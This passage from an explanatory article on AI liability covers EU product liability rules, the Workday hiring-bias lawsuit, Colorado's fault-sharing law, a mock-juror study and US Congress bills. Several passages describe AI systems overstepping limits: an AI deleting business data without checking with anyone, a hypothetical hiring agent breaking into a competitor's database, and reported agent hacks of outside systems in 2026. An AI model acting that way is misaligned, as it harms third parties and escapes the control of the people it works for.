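The directive generally doesn't make hospitals liable for programs they buy, so patients have to sue them under national law, usually for negligence. A hospital counts as a manufacturer if it builds its own program, or if it substantially modifies another's without the vendor's consent and puts it into service. If a vendor recommended retraining a model on the hospital's own data, as Epic did, a hospital that followed the recommendation would probably not become a manufacturer.

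Under the directive, a vendor escapes liability if it proves that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries may remove this defence for some products. A vendor can also argue that the defect appeared after the sale, but not if the vendor controls updates and the defect came from an update or from the lack of a necessary safety update. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business, which partly answers Howard's worry about free tools.

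### The harms that the directive leaves out

Only people can claim under the directive, so a hospital that lost money because of a false accuracy figure cannot. They can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. An older applicant who misses out on a job because of the hiring tool therefore has no claim unless the rejection made them ill. Air Canada's overcharged customer and the publishers in Munich would have had no claim either.

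The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of these cases. It covered fault-based claims against both buyers and vendors, and it was not limited to injury and property damage. A court could have ordered an employer or vendor to disclose evidence about a high-risk hiring tool. If the applicant proved that either had breached a relevant duty, the court could, under certain conditions, have presumed that the breach produced the tool's ranking.

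The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Critics had argued that a third law would add cost and confusion when companies already had to deal with the AI Act and the new product rules. The applicant still has some protection because EU equality law already requires an employer to disprove discrimination once an applicant has shown facts that suggest it. But an applicant who never sees the tool will find it hard to collect those facts, and the equality rules focus on the employer.

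### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, job applicants are using older discrimination laws to sue a vendor. Derek Mobley alleges that the screening software Workday sells to employers discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. He was not applying to work at Workday, so he argued that it acted as the employers' agent.

In July 2024 a federal court in California let Derek Mobley's discrimination claims against Workday, which sells hiring software, proceed (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court relied heavily on how much the software allegedly decided by itself. This gives vendors a reason to leave decisions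 to people, but also to describe automated tools as advisory.

In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants, possibly millions of them, to join the age claim. In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over a neutral practice that hurts older people more. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to HR Dive.

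In the latest reported order, on 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims against Workday under California law because it allegedly designed and ran the tools there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). She rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability, holding that California law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in discrimination. She dismissed some other claims because the plaintiffs had added them without permission. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

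A vendor can be better placed than any one employer to detect discrimination by its software. Suppose 100 employers use the same tool and each wrongly rejects five older applicants a year. Five rejections could easily look like chance to an employer, but the vendor can see all 500 and correct the tool for everyone. An applicant rejected by all 100 employers could also bring one lawsuit against the vendor instead of 100 against the employers.

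If only the vendor were liable, employers would not have to pay for errors they caused themselves. An employer might configure a hiring tool to prefer recent graduates, which would exclude many older people even if the underlying software was fair. A good rule therefore has to base liability on who caused the particular error.

### Colorado's move to relative fault

Colorado has tried three ways of dividing responsibility for high-stakes AI. Its 2024 act required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. It also required both to disclose information and manage risks. This resembled negligence law, with developers and deployers each owing a separate duty.

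The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), as first introduced, would have made the vendor and the employer jointly and severally liable. The vendor could have avoided liability by proving that the employer misused the tool, that the vendor had taken every reasonable step to prevent the misuse, and that the vendor either could not have foreseen it or had specifically forbidden it.

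The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the 2024 act, dropped the duty of reasonable care. If an applicant sues for discrimination under state law, the court divides fault between vendor and employer according to how much each contributed. The law creates no new joint and several liability. If an applicant wins $100,000 and the court assigns 60% of the fault to a bankrupt vendor, the applicant may receive only the employer's $40,000, whereas under the 2025 proposal the employer would have owed the full $100,000.

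A Colorado applicant shouldn't have to argue, as Mobley did, that the vendor was the employer's agent, because developers can be liable under the state's law. The vendor is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to in a contract. An employer that uses a scheduling program to reject applicants would therefore be liable alone. This rule is useful because a vendor that advertises its product for hiring can't later tell a court that hiring was a misuse.

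The law also says that a contract can't make one company pay for discrimination damages that result from the other's own conduct, with an exception that protects vendors whose customers go beyond the intended use. A large vendor therefore can't shift its share of liability to a small employer. But a vendor with a fair tool apparently can't promise to cover its customers' discrimination damages either, even though such a promise can be good evidence of quality. Both companies can still buy insurance.

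From 1 January 2027, vendors must tell employers about a tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, types of training data and known limitations. They don't have to measure how often it makes mistakes. A vendor that never tests its tool on older applicants may therefore have less to disclose than one that does, although a court could count the lack of testing as part of its fault. An employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of rejecting them, explain the tool's role. If they ask, the employer must also offer a human review where this is "commercially reasonable".

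Only the state's attorney general can enforce these disclosure duties. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before facing enforcement. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one employee's time. That is very little for a law that covers hiring, lending, housing, insurance and education. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, reported in May that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the law's start.

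This law would barely help the patient with the missed tumour. It exempts medical devices under FDA oversight from the disclosure duties, and its rule on fault covers only discrimination. That rule could apply if the program missed tumours more often in Black patients, but otherwise the patient would have to rely on malpractice and product liability law.

### What mock jurors do with the AI's share of the blame

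When a law divides fault by percentage, the result depends on who chooses the percentages, and in many American cases that is a jury. In a three-phase experiment, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how 199 Americans recruited online would divide fault. Each participant judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript, and an AI system that deleted business data.

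1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company behind the AI, and the AI system itself.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault among the other three.
3. Participants learned how courts turn percentages into money, then divided the fault again while a calculator showed what each party would owe. Some learned rules under which a small change in fault changes the payment only slightly. Others learned a rule with a threshold, such as joint and several liability, where a small change can move the whole bill.

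In the first phase, 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. One wrote that the AI deserved the most blame because it had deleted data without checking with anyone. These participants gave 97 answers that assigned the AI some fault. In 71 of them (73%), some of the AI's share moved to the victim, the user or both in the second phase, rather than all of it going to the company.

Three participants in the manuscript case started by assigning 10% of the responsibility to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then gave the AI's whole 15% to the company. Another divided it among the other three roughly in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and cut the company's to 30%.

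The 73% figure counts an answer as shifting blame even if it divides a missing party's share proportionally, as American courts often do. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also used a stricter measure, which counts only shifts to the victim or user beyond a proportional increase. By that measure, 26 of 95 answers (27%) shifted blame.

These choices can make a large difference to the victim. The table shows how the three participants' answers would apply to a $100,000 loss if the user had no money.

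| Final fault: victim, company, user | Victim collects if each pays only its own share | Victim collects under joint and several liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10%, 55%, 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12%, 47%, 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25%, 30%, 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The table shows why this helps when blame shifts to a user who can't pay. The proposal doesn't restore what victims lose when jurors shift blame to them instead, which was the only shift in 23 of the 97 answers. It resembles Hay and Spier's idea of making the manufacturer cover what a poor user can't pay, except that the company must be at least partly at fault.

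The usual objection is that a company with 1% of the fault could have to pay nearly everything. Jurors who knew this might also invent a little fault to make a rich company pay. The experiment found little sign of that. Only 3.9% of answers crossed the relevant threshold after participants learned about such a rule, compared with 2.3% in the comparison group. But the groups were small, and for the rule that makes a company pay everything once it has at least 51% of the fault, the data are consistent with an effect of up to 15 percentage points. The researchers also didn't tell participants whether the user could pay, which real jurors might guess.

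Every participant in the second phase received the same instruction, so there was no comparison group to show how many people might have changed their answers simply because the researchers asked again. The participants also answered alone, without hearing lawyers or other jurors.

The study's largest gap on the choice between buyers and vendors is that it treats the company that builds the AI and the company that deploys it as one. Nguyen and colleagues reason that two companies can divide the cost by contract, but a hospital facing a vendor's standard disclaimers might not be able to. The experiment also can't show how jurors would divide fault between the two companies.

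### Four proposals in Congress

The four main liability proposals in the US Congress would put the cost on quite different parties, and none of them was law by early December 2026.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from liability when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their AI to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical details of its model and explain its known limitations and failures. It would lose the protection for reckless or deliberate misconduct. The argument for the bill is that professionals know their clients and can choose better tools if vendors disclose more. The supervision model partly supports this argument, since professional liability works well when buyers can see how accurate a tool is.

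But the bill has the same weakness as the learned intermediary doctrine, because general warnings don't identify individual errors. It would also leave patients with no claim against a vendor that was careless but not reckless. The exchange would be more attractive if vendors had to publish independently measured error rates for each medical use.

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that AI companies and their business customers should divide the risk by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms, and that the companies should get protection from lawsuits. A vendor might accept much more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. A reader replied that the hard question concerns injured people who have no contract with the developer. Hyperdimensional suggests that the contracts could include compensation for them, but a hospital and a vendor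 have little reason to offer patients generous compensation unless the law requires it.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill from the Democratic senator Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Developers could not use contracts to escape this liability. Deployers would be liable as developers if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it.

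For the patient, the bill would settle whether the scan-reading program is a product, which is also a central dispute in the lawsuits against OpenAI. It would give vendors a reason to fix faults that hospitals can't see. Opponents can reasonably worry that lawsuits would drive out small developers or make vendors withdraw tools that help more patients than they harm. The bill would also be poorly suited to errors caused by a hospital's own threshold or workflow.

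The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). For example, a developer could be liable if an employer asked its AI agent to find job candidates and the agent, without being told to, broke into the staff database of a competitor that had no contract with anyone involved. The risk is realistic, since Nguyen and colleagues note that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations' systems in 2026.

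The strongest argument for the draft is that developers train these models and are usually best placed to prevent such behaviour. However, the employer decides how much access the agent gets. If the developer always pays, the employer has less reason to limit that access, just as a fully protected expert in the supervision model has less reason to check.

On 30 September 2026, senators from both parties proposed making both the makers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents and other harms. Holding both liable makes sense where each controls a different precaution, such as when the maker controls the model's training and the user controls the agent's passwords.

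Criminal liability is harder to justify for a user who could not have known what an agent would do, and it could punish a maker for the acts of a determined criminal. A company can insure against damages and include them in its prices, but it can't do the same with a prison sentence, so careful companies might stop offering or using agents for legitimate work.

Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.
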